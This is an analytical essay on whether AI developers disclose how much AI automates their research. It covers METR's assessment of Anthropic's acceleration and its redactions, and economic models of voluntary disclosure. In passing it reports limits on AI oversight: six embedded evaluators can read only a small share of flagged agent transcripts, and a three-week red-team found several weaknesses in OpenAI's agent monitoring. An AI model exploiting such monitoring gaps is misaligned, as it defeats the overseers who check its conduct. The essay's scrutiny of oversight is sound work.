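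Anthropic also told the two audiences different things about pace. In the draft, it said that staying at the frontier inherently involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models. Thezvi reads the October filing as saying that the company would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but slow down only if the whole industry did. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and said that the company wouldn't bend to business pressure. These statements are compatible if Anthropic expects to be confident in its models' safety without long delays, but the public promise leaves out the commercial reasons it is hard to keep.

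### Reasons to play it down

A higher automation figure would sometimes be expensive for the company, although the fundraising argument rests on the assumption that it is always better. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* described Anthropic's policy as of March 2025. The company would have to put new security protections in place before releasing a model if it concluded that the model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job or speed up development too much.

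Anthropic therefore judges whether a threshold has been crossed and also bears the consequences if it has. Its evidence has sometimes left much room for judgement, as with the small staff surveys used for two of its system cards. Nothing shows that the company slanted those answers, but a team with a model ready to release has an obvious reason to hope that it stays below the threshold.

Regulators and the public can also harm a company. Anthropic warned investors that progress too fast for its safeguards could lead to "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". OpenAI has already faced something similar. Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* confirms that OpenAI filed a confidential draft for an IPO in June, but by October its plans were on hold. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,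 had called a listing that year "ill-advised" amid safety concerns.

Anthropic's investors seemed less worried. Sixteen days after the company warned that it might soon reach its acceleration threshold, it sold its shares for $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Investors may have liked the prospect of acceleration, or they may simply have been responding to the third-quarter revenue reported in the same amendment, which was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter.

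A company under both pressures would want a figure that shows impressive progress with humans still in charge. Anthropic's index, with AI leading 26% of the work and none of it fully autonomous, fits that description very well. But an honest measurement of a company partway through automating its research would fit it too. A critic who attributes every high figure to salesmanship and every low one to evasion can explain any figure, so the figures can't support the theory.

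### Figures that spoil a growth story

The critics' view can be tested if it implies that companies withhold awkward figures, but companies have published several. OpenAI published its agents' intervention rate in the same post that announced its automated intern. The press noticed, and 吕 told Chinese readers that the agents needed frequent help on tasks longer than four hours and that deciding what to do was their weakest point. Anthropic reported how rarely its models improved on a researcher's good decision, and it cautioned readers about its own figure of an eightfold rise in code. Google's chief executive put the gain in engineering speed at only about 10%.

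These disclosures weaken the companies' case to investors that they will grow, particularly OpenAI's intervention rate, because it qualifies the word "automated", which investors would remember from the announcement. They rule out the simplest version of the theory, that companies publish only good news.

They are weaker evidence against selection in general, because all four came with a more flattering figure that made a better headline. A report that most of the hard tasks still need people also isn't bad news to everybody, since it can reassure anyone afraid of losing control.

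A better test compares two figures that take about the same effort to produce and would help a rival equally. Version-control records show which lines AI wrote and how many of those lines engineers later removed or rewrote, and a company could compare that rate with the one for human code. The rate would need interpreting, because people also rewrite good code, but so does the share of code written by AI. Google has reported the share since 2024, and Anthropic puts its own near the top of its June post. Figures from any company on how well AI's code holds up are hard to find. Effort explains little of that difference, and fear of rivals explains even less, so the evidence that companies disclose selectively is strongest here.

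It's also a case about what companies leave out, and nobody has to be lying for it to be true.

### Why fraud law catches lies more easily

US authorities have punished companies for making false claims to investors about AI. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. Delphia had claimed to feed its clients' data into machine learning models that chose investments, but it had not. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings.

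The SEC's case against Presto Automation, settled in January 2025 without a fine, is closer to research automation. Presto sold a system that took spoken orders at drive-through restaurants, and it claimed the system removed the need for human order-takers. According to the SEC, the vast majority of orders needed human help. Presto had in effect hidden a high intervention rate, the kind of figure that OpenAI published about its own agents.

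In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $42 million. He had told them that AI completed purchases on the app without human involvement, except in rare cases. Prosecutors alleged that the actual automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors, many in the Philippines, made the purchases by hand.

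In each of these cases, investigators could compare a claim with what the company did and find that the claim was false. Anthropic, by contrast, has described how it arrived at its 26% figure and conceded that the rating is partly subjective. An investigator who reviewed the same records and got 20% would have found a difference of opinion rather than fraud.

Leaving out a less flattering figure is even harder to punish. Part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements and half-truths, which mislead because of what they leave out. But in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate that part. Suppose a company reports that AI writes 80% of its code and doesn't mention that engineers rewrite AI's code twice as often as their own. A shareholder suing under the rule would have to prove that the 80% was misleading without the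 rewrite rate, that investors would have cared, and that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless. If the company had also warned that lines of code overstate productivity, as Anthropic did, the suit would probably fail.

The law is stricter about a prospectus. Investors can sue over a misleading registration statement without proving that the company meant to mislead them, and the special protection that public companies get for forecasts doesn't apply to an initial offering. These rules give a company good reason to word its prospectus more carefully than its blog, but they don't create a general duty to publish rewrite rates, intervention rates or other automation metrics. A company that leaves such a figure out of both runs little legal risk unless the omission makes something it did say misleading.

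## What METR saw at Anthropic and what the public was shown

When a company doesn't publish a figure, outsiders usually can't tell whether it has one. Anthropic is a partial exception, because METR has compared some of the company's private records with its public statements. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and they published their assessment on 5 November. The same day, they published a review of Anthropic's August risk report, after reading both the public and private versions.

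### Eleven weeks of access

According to McCandlish's statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic began the process earlier in the year because it expected its progress to keep accelerating. METR asked for a lot of sensitive data and got most of it.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and records of what its agents had spent on them. It also shared the history of its gains in algorithmic efficiency and of how well it had used its chips and data. METR's summary, quoted by thezvi, also lists lines of code, pull requests, spending on agents over time and each team's answers to surveys about uplift. METR also saw forecasts of a future model's performance.

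METR interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of topics that were fixed in advance and excluded the most sensitive ones. It worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. METR believes nobody at the company knows more than they do about measuring acceleration. Their help probably prevented some misreadings, but it also means that Anthropic's specialists had prepared much of the evidence METR saw.

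METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it couldn't rerun the benchmarks to check the scores.

Anthropic didn't pay for the assessment. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them. METR's *Updates* page lists commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Offending Anthropic wouldn't threaten METR's funding, but METR couldn't do this kind of work if the company stopped cooperating.

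### What Anthropic removed

METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions. In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence and the detailed description of the data METR had used, so the public has only a summary. METR says it has described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either in the text or in a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

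The following comparison draws on the published accounts of the assessment.

| Subject | What METR had | What reached the public |
|---|---|---|
| Model capabilities | Scores for unreleased models, sample tasks, agent spending | How fast scores grew, with unreleased models included |
| Training compute | Figures for many areas of training | METR's conclusion that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration |
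| Bottlenecks | Evidence on algorithms, compute and data | METR's conclusion, without the analysis |
| Staff opinion | Surveys by team, informal polls, about 15 interviews | An average from the polls and a few remarks |
| Size of the acceleration | Evidence for more detailed estimates | A rough estimate with a wide range |

The redactions about bottlenecks are the most damaging, because the future pace of research depends on those bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. The public version doesn't show which facts changed METR's mind, so outside experts can't judge whether those facts would have changed theirs.

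Much of the hidden evidence also has several plausible interpretations. METR says that its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to interpret it as a whole. METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### How much faster

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Some of the team disagreed.

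METR would not have expected this conclusion. It explains that research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in compute, so a company would probably have to increase some other input a great deal to accelerate markedly. Thezvi, who was not surprised, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's staff accepted a higher number after seeing the private evidence, which suggests that the evidence was fairly persuasive, though readers can't judge it for themselves.

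The main public evidence is Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI, whose scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer version, that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

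The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and leaves out the choice of which models to include. METR also had to make an assumption about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, because the harder the hardest tasks are compared with the rest, the bigger a step forward it is to solve them. Under other assumptions METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, but a reader who saw only the interval would think the data had ruled that out.

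The comparison may also overstate the recent acceleration because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. Suppose its scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast. If a more typical pace for the company would have been 13 points a year, the later pace is only about 1.5 times as fast as normal.

METR gives reasons why the index could be wrong in either direction. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index might exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. But METR also notes that some growth rates have recently risen further, and that the index has sometimes understated gains in practical impact.

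### What the unreleased models added

Anthropic had already published a similar estimate, an acceleration of 1.7, in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

Besides accounting for the extra 0.2, those models help distinguish a lasting increase in Anthropic's pace from a single jump. Thezvi notes that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and then continued at its old rate. Suppose an index normally rises 10 points a year, and one unusually good model adds 5 more. Growth that year is 15 points, or 1.5 times the normal rate. If nothing else has changed, the next year brings 10 points, and the two-year average falls to 12.5, or 1.25 times the normal rate. If the pace has increased to 15 points a year, the average stays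 at 1.5 times. In METR's analysis, the later models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

Outsiders had no access to that evidence, because the latest models were in use only inside Anthropic. METR could place them on the timeline by the date most employees got access. That date is more useful than a launch date for tracking how AI affects research, because a model can start helping to build its successor long before anyone outside the company hears of it.

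### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. This estimate is subjective, and METR is very uncertain about it. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

This is hard to settle because the staff METR interviewed gave different explanations. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could be right about their own teams. Staff mostly described AI as an assistant, with some early signs of more autonomous work in parts of model training.

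The most dramatic number in the assessment, and the one METR trusts least, comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted by emoji. People using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR called the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put so little effort into answering, and it didn't treat individual productivity gains as a measure of the company's acceleration.

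### The factor of two

Anthropic's August risk report covers the period up to 15 July 2026. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Brinsa reports that its central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From numbers in that version, METR calculated that research was moving 1.97 times as fast on one of the company's leading indicators, and thought readers would have learned more if Anthropic had called the result roughly two. KSL quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

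The public sentence was true as a statement of Anthropic's best guess, but a reader would have taken it to mean that the company was safely below two, perhaps at 1.5, when Anthropic privately thought it might already be above two.

The difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The 2025 text defined this as a year of progress equal to two years at the average pace of early 2018 to early 2024. A company that may have reached twice that pace has to decide whether it has crossed the threshold, while one at 1.5 times that pace still has time to prepare.

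METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because an early-warning threshold gives warning only if models cross it while the risk is still low.

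Anthropic had told investors on 2 November that no existing model had reached the threshold, although it was still assessing the data. After METR's assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra wrote that, based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold.

They may have disagreed partly because there are at least three ways to define a doubling. The 2025 policy compared progress with the pace of 2018 to 2024, METR compared it with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and the August report compared research with AI to research without it. These definitions can give very different results. Suppose Anthropic's models used to improve by 100 units a year and now improve by 190, and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 90, or 72 units. If AI contributed nothing in the earlier period, progress without AI would now be 190 − 72 = 118 units a year,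 so AI makes progress 190/118 ≈ 1.6 times as fast. But AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025. If it accounted for 20 of the original 100 units, progress without AI would now be only 98 units a year, so AI makes progress 190/98 ≈ 1.9 times as fast.

So "not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible estimate under the August report's definition, even using METR's later numbers. That makes it harder to accuse Anthropic of hiding a clear breach, but it doesn't excuse leaving out how close the estimate was, because readers can't account for the choice of baseline unless the company tells them it could change the answer.

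METR's correction also came late, reaching the public 113 days after the period the risk report covered. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made as much progress in that time as it previously would have in about seven and a half months. The Indian Express reports that two more unreleased models finished training between August and October.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi had called the August report a moderately positive update, provided that Anthropic wasn't silently omitting the worst. METR found that, on research speed, Anthropic had omitted the more worrying half of its own estimate.

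### An earlier report with thin evidence

METR had already criticized Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026. Its review, published in May, examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence in the original report was inadequate. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that came out after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

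Much of the criticism concerned a staff survey. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of fewer than 20 people, such as the one for the Opus 4.6 system card, a single answer is more than 5% of the total. METR recommended a larger sample, finer answer options and other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

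The miscount was probably an honest mistake, but it supported Anthropic's conclusion, and readers of the public summary couldn't have spotted it. After METR's review, Anthropic planned changes to the public report. This is a modest argument for outside review even when a company doesn't mean to mislead.

The February report made stronger claims than its weak evidence supported. By August, Anthropic had much stronger evidence, including indicators good enough for METR to calculate a figure from them, but that month's report showed readers too little of it.

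### Whether the data existed

Anthropic had much of the data that outsiders want, including headcount, compute figures, efficiency gains, surveys by team and agent spending over time, and could give it to METR within eleven weeks. Several of these correspond closely to metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed in March. Preparing the data took little staff time for a company of Anthropic's size. If the two researchers who worked most closely with METR spent half their time on it, that came to about 11 working weeks between them.

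The cost explanation works better for interpretation. Anthropic's best-informed staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI, and METR, with nearly everything it had asked for, still ended up with a range from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic couldn't have given a precise figure even if it had been fully candid. But it could have published the range and its reasons for doubt, as METR has now done.

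Fear of competitors is a good explanation for the redactions, but not for the August wording. Rivals can't copy anything from the admission that research may have doubled in speed, and in November Anthropic left that admission in METR's review, which it had the right to redact.

The August report also fits poorly with the claim that Anthropic exaggerates automation to impress investors. The public version made the acceleration look smaller than the private version did, three months before the company sold its shares. That fits better with the opposite incentive, to stay below a threshold that would bring new obligations and unwelcome attention. The difference may also be innocent, if whoever prepared the public version just shortened a complicated estimate to its central value. The private text is consistent with both explanations, but a company determined to conceal the acceleration would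 be unlikely to invite METR to measure it.

Anthropic volunteered for this assessment, and companies that volunteer are likely to be the ones that measure their research most carefully and have the least to hide. Other companies may not keep similar records or describe them as fairly. A doubling of Anthropic's pace also doesn't mean that the whole industry's pace doubled. If Anthropic gained some of its speed by adopting methods that other developers already used, the industry accelerated less.

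### Evaluators who stay

METR's next reports on Anthropic may contain fewer gaps. In his September essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they received company hardware, office space and internal tools. The acceleration assessment still had two weeks left, but McCandlish says it was a separate project that began well before then.

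The publication terms of the October arrangement are much better for outsiders. In the acceleration assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public. Now it can ask to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR may describe what kind of information the company removed and say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

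If Anthropic applied those terms to research speed, it would have difficulty removing a staff survey or a headcount. Whether it could remove a breakdown of efficiency gains is less clear, because the breakdown could include details of the architecture. Anthropic could also argue that some of what drives its research falls outside the arrangement, which covers risks, incidents and safety practices.

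METR is so far the only evaluator with this degree of access. Anthropic lets some others publish without its approval but gives them less information. Groups that do narrow reviews, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic's agent monitoring, for example, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. If each of the six read 50 a day and did nothing else, they would get through 1,500 a week, or 1.5%. They can still learn a lot by sampling, and they don't need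 to read every transcript to answer some questions, such as how fast the index is growing. But if six people reported no problems, that would be weak evidence that there were none.

Other companies have given METR access for different purposes. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in METR's study of rogue agents early in 2026. In a project METR published in October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and they found several. Neither project measured how much AI was speeding up research. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included no assessment of research speed at another company, but the list isn't conclusive because it also omitted the assessment of Anthropic.

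When METR's assessment came out, McCandlish said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its research speed "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR is well placed to check that analysis because it has already seen much of the underlying data. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had again left out the upper half of an estimate, even if it couldn't show them the evidence.

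## Whether market pressure will fill the gaps

Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access. Optimists expect other companies to become more open too, because investors, customers and the press will come to distrust those that don't.

OpenAI wrote in September that it was sharing its early results partly to "encourage a norm of public disclosure" and to help the field agree on how to measure automation. It plans to keep sharing results even if no law requires it to, while balancing openness against the need to protect security and proprietary information.

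吕 made a similar argument based on rivalry. Once Anthropic had published its figures, a rival that didn't follow might look as if it was hiding something. That could start a disclosure race, which would give the public and regulators more ways to judge how fast AI is developing.

The events of September don't show that a race to disclose had begun. Anthropic published its index eleven days after OpenAI's post, but had probably started work on it before seeing the post. Fortune (2026) did give OpenAI some credit for publishing, calling its post an "unusually granular picture" of automated research.

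### How silence can unravel

The economists Grossman and Milgrom separately published a stronger version of the argument in 1981. They predicted unravelling, in which outsiders treat silence as bad news and so push every company but the worst to disclose.

In a simple model, many companies have values spread evenly from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Each company knows its own value, can reveal it truthfully at no cost, and wants outsiders to rate it as highly as possible. Outsiders know all of this except which company has which value.

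If all the companies stay silent, outsiders rate each of them at the average, 0.5. Every company worth more than 0.5 is then underrated, so it discloses. The remaining silent companies are worth between 0 and 0.5, so outsiders cut their rating to 0.25. Companies worth between 0.25 and 0.5 are now underrated, so they disclose too. The rating for silence falls to 0.125 and keeps halving until only a company worth exactly 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

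The process can't stop at any threshold T above zero. If every company below T stayed silent, outsiders would rate those companies at T/2, so a company just below T would rather reveal its value of almost T.

If automation data worked like this, the companies with the most impressive figures would publish first and the next best would soon follow. Anthropic and OpenAI could be the first two, and a third may still publish later, since an index like Anthropic's takes time to build.

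### When disclosure has a cost

Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if companies lose something by disclosing, such as an advantage over competitors. Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, explains that silence then becomes ambiguous, because a silent company may have bad news or good news that isn't good enough to outweigh what it would lose by disclosing.

Call the cost c. A company worth x that discloses is left with x − c, while a silent one gets T/2 as before. The company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so

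T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

With c = 0.15, the lowest 30% of companies, those worth less than 0.30, stay silent. A company worth 0.4 discloses because it would have 0.25 left, more than the 0.15 it would get by staying silent. A company worth 0.2 stays silent because disclosing would leave it with only 0.05. If c reached 0.5, even the best company would gain nothing by disclosing, and all of them could stay silent.

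The cost of disclosing a figure matters only relative to how much the figure could change a company's value. If that is up to $100 billion, disclosure would have to cost $15 billion to keep the lowest 30% of companies silent, but if it is only $100 million, $15 million would be enough. This may be why companies don't publish dull figures such as the size of each research team, since investors would hardly reward them for it.

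Zhu suggests that the cost of disclosure, c, may fall over time, which would lower the threshold for disclosing. If c dropped from 0.15 to 0.05 after a year, the share of companies that stay silent would shrink from 30% to 10%. Market pressure is therefore more likely to lead companies to disclose last year's compute split than this quarter's.

The model gives less reason for optimism about a voluntary norm. Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that a company would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Disclosure raises outsiders' ratings of some companies and lowers their ratings of others, but the average stays at 0.5. With c = 0.15, 70% of the companies incur the disclosure cost, an average loss of 0.105 across all companies. The companies as a group would therefore do better if none disclosed, though the public and competitors may gain from what they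 learn.

### When outsiders don't know who has the figure

A company can also withhold a bad figure if investors think it might not have one. Dye made this argument in 1985, and Jung and Kwon developed it in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). Investors can't tell whether a silent manager has no information or has bad news, so companies with bad news can hide among those with no information.

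Let p be the probability that a company has the figure, and assume that disclosing is free again. A company without the figure can't prove that it lacks it. Two kinds of company are silent:

- Companies without the figure make up 1 − p of the total, and their average value is 0.5.
- Companies that have the figure but fall below the threshold make up pT of the total, and their average value is T/2.

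Outsiders rate a silent company at the average of the two groups, weighted by size. At the threshold, a company is indifferent between that rating and revealing T:

T = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pT × T/2] / [(1 − p) + pT]

Multiplying both sides by the denominator, doubling, and collecting the terms gives

pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0.

The positive solution is T = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). For p = 0.5, this is 0.707/1.707, or about 0.41. For p = 0.9, it is 0.316/1.316, or about 0.24.

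| Chance that a company has the figure | Informed companies stay silent below | Share of all companies that are silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding a figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

So a company can still benefit from hiding a bad figure even when outsiders are 90% sure that it has one. But as p rises, it becomes less plausible that a silent company has nothing to report. The last column shows that the share of silent companies hiding a figure rises from less than half when p is 50% to about two thirds when p is 90%.

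Outsiders now know from METR's assessment that Anthropic has efficiency figures and surveys by team. The assessment probably also made it seem a little more likely that other frontier developers have such records, since they have similar reasons to keep them. Outsiders could learn more by asking each company which figures it tracks, without asking for the figures themselves. A company that named any could no longer appear to have measured nothing.

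Smith suggests using the cost model where managers clearly have the information, and the Dye model where disclosure costs are low but investors can't tell what managers know. By that rule, the cost model applies to secrecy about research headcount, because every company knows how many people it employs. The Dye model better fits secrecy about how often engineers rewrite AI-written code, since a company might never have counted.

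### Audiences that want different news

The downside of disclosure also depends on how rivals react. Smith distinguishes news that is specific to one company from news about the whole market. If OpenAI reported excellent results from its research agents, a rival might decide that it couldn't catch up and invest less. The announcement would then please investors and discourage a competitor, so OpenAI would want to publish it. But the rival might instead conclude that such agents work, and so spend more on its own agents. Sharing good news would then have a downside for OpenAI.

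In a 1994 model by Gigler, which Raghunandan (2015) summarises in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)*, a company makes statements about demand for its product that nobody can check. It is selling shares, so it wants investors to think that demand is high, but it wants its rival to think that demand is low so that the rival will produce less.

If the company talked to investors privately, it would always exaggerate, so investors would ignore it. A rival would ignore its private complaints about weak demand for the same reason. A public statement is more believable because an exaggeration meant for investors would also encourage the rival. But these opposing temptations keep the company only roughly honest, so it can credibly give a range but not an exact value. Even a range is credible only if the company is raising neither too little nor too much money. If it is raising a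 great deal, impressing investors matters so much that it would exaggerate anyway.

An AI company is in a similar position if the second audience is a regulator. When it publicly tells investors that AI is transforming its research, the regulator also learns that there may be something to regulate. The public claim therefore deserves more trust than the same claim in a private pitch. An unaudited figure of 26% is still best read as roughly a quarter.

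The companies furthest ahead can also stay silent because they fear intervention. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which another party can harm a company and is more likely to do so after good news, so companies may disclose only moderate values.

In the earlier example of companies spread from 0 to 1, suppose a regulator's rules cost a company 0.6 if it discloses a value above 0.8. In one possible outcome, companies between about 0.43 and 0.8 disclose and the rest stay silent. Outsiders rate each silent company at about 0.43, the average for a group made up of the worst 43% and the best 20%. The best company would be left with only 0.4 if it disclosed, so it stays silent. Likewise, an AI developer far ahead of the others in automating its research might disclose as little as one far behind.

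### What the models take for granted

In the simplest models, each company has one value that everybody measures the same way, but an AI company can choose from dozens of automation metrics. If it has three unrelated metrics, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and publishes only the highest, that figure will average 0.75, though the metrics average 0.5. Outsiders can allow for this if they know about all three. Otherwise, they will overrate the company and won't notice that two figures are missing.

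Unravelling also requires honest disclosures. Smith notes that an audit or the threat of a lawsuit may ensure honesty, but no auditor certifies that AI wrote 80% of a company's code or led 26% of its research. A company that is behind can match its rivals' figures by using a looser definition. If that is easy, a high figure no longer proves that a company is ahead, so a company gains less by publishing one.

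The most basic problem is that people disagree about which figures are good news. If a company doesn't say how often humans correct its agents, an investor may suspect that the agents need constant help, while a safety researcher may suspect that nobody is checking them. A high rate would confirm the investor's fear and a low rate would confirm the researcher's, so the company can't be sure that publishing the figure would improve its reputation overall.

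In some ways the models underestimate how much companies will disclose. Smith cites research showing that managers forecast bad news more often than the models can explain. Managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may worry that shareholders will sue if they hide a problem. The same motives could explain why OpenAI published its agents' intervention rate, which the simple models would predict only if hiding the rate looked even worse than publishing it.

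Evidence on whether competition leads companies to disclose more is mixed. Li (2010), in *The impacts of product market competition on the quantity and quality of voluntary disclosures*, found that companies disclosed more when they faced potential new competitors but less when they faced existing ones. Frontier AI has a few large developers already competing with one another, so the second finding seems more relevant, and it counts against the idea that competition will push them to disclose more. However, Li found weaker effects for industry leaders, and found that competition improved the quality of disclosures, partly by making profit forecasts less optimistic.

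### Three editions of the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published since 2023, is the best measure of how AI companies' openness has changed. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that companies build products on. The researchers check whether a developer discloses adequate information on 100 indicators, such as the data and compute used to train its main model, and let the developer dispute its scores before publishing them.

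Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, give the results of all three editions.

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public material | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers compiled the other six | 41 | 95 |

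The rise in 2024 is encouraging because much of it came from new disclosures. When researchers asked companies to fill in a report, they released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The companies evidently already had some of the missing information, and a direct request followed by a public ranking was enough to get them to release it.

That improvement didn't last, although the 2025 scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced many indicators and made several harder to meet. It also added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14, but companies already in the index lost points too. Anthropic fell by 5, OpenAI by 14 and Mistral by 37, while Meta fell from 60 to 31, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports. Tougher indicators may account for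 part of this, but they don't explain why AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2025, after disclosing them in 2024.

Wan and colleagues also found that five major developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one. Unravelling would have pushed their scores much higher. For many of the topics companies are most secretive about, Wan and colleagues don't expect current market forces to improve disclosure.

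The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may want to know where training data came from because they could face legal trouble over it. They have less reason to ask how far a supplier has automated its own research, so the pressure that may have led IBM to disclose more is unlikely to make companies disclose automation data.

None of the 100 indicators for 2025 measures how much AI research is done by AI. The closest ones cover compute used for experiments, how a company divides compute among its teams, and how it organises its staff. Anthropic, one of the two most open companies on automation, was among the six that didn't submit a report, so a company that publishes measurements it designed itself won't necessarily report on someone else's indicators.

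### Companies that report no research

Companies can leave out even a required figure for years, as an older example shows. US accounting rules require companies to report any relevant spending on research and development. Yet around half of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange report no figure, not even zero, according to *Innovation disclosure in times of uncertainty*, which cites Koh and Reeb.

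Koh and Reeb (2015), in *Missing R&D*, used patents to check whether companies that didn't report an R&D figure were really doing no research. They found that 10.5% of these companies had applied for and received patents, 14 times the rate among companies that reported spending zero. An outsider who read every blank as a zero would therefore have been wrong about many companies.

The patenting companies with missing figures were also more likely to report research spending after they changed auditor for reasons outside their control. A new auditor doesn't cause a company to start doing research, so at least some of them must have had research spending to report before the change. They weren't necessarily hiding it, as *Innovation disclosure in times of uncertainty* lists other possible reasons for the missing figures, including trouble separating research from general expenses and inattention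 where enforcement is weak.

Companies that didn't report research spending were not always minor innovators. *Mismeasuring Innovation Around the World* found that, in an international sample, patenting companies with no reported research spending averaged 23.69 patents a year, compared with 25.73 for companies that did report it. These averages leave out companies with neither reported research spending nor patents, many of which may have done no research.

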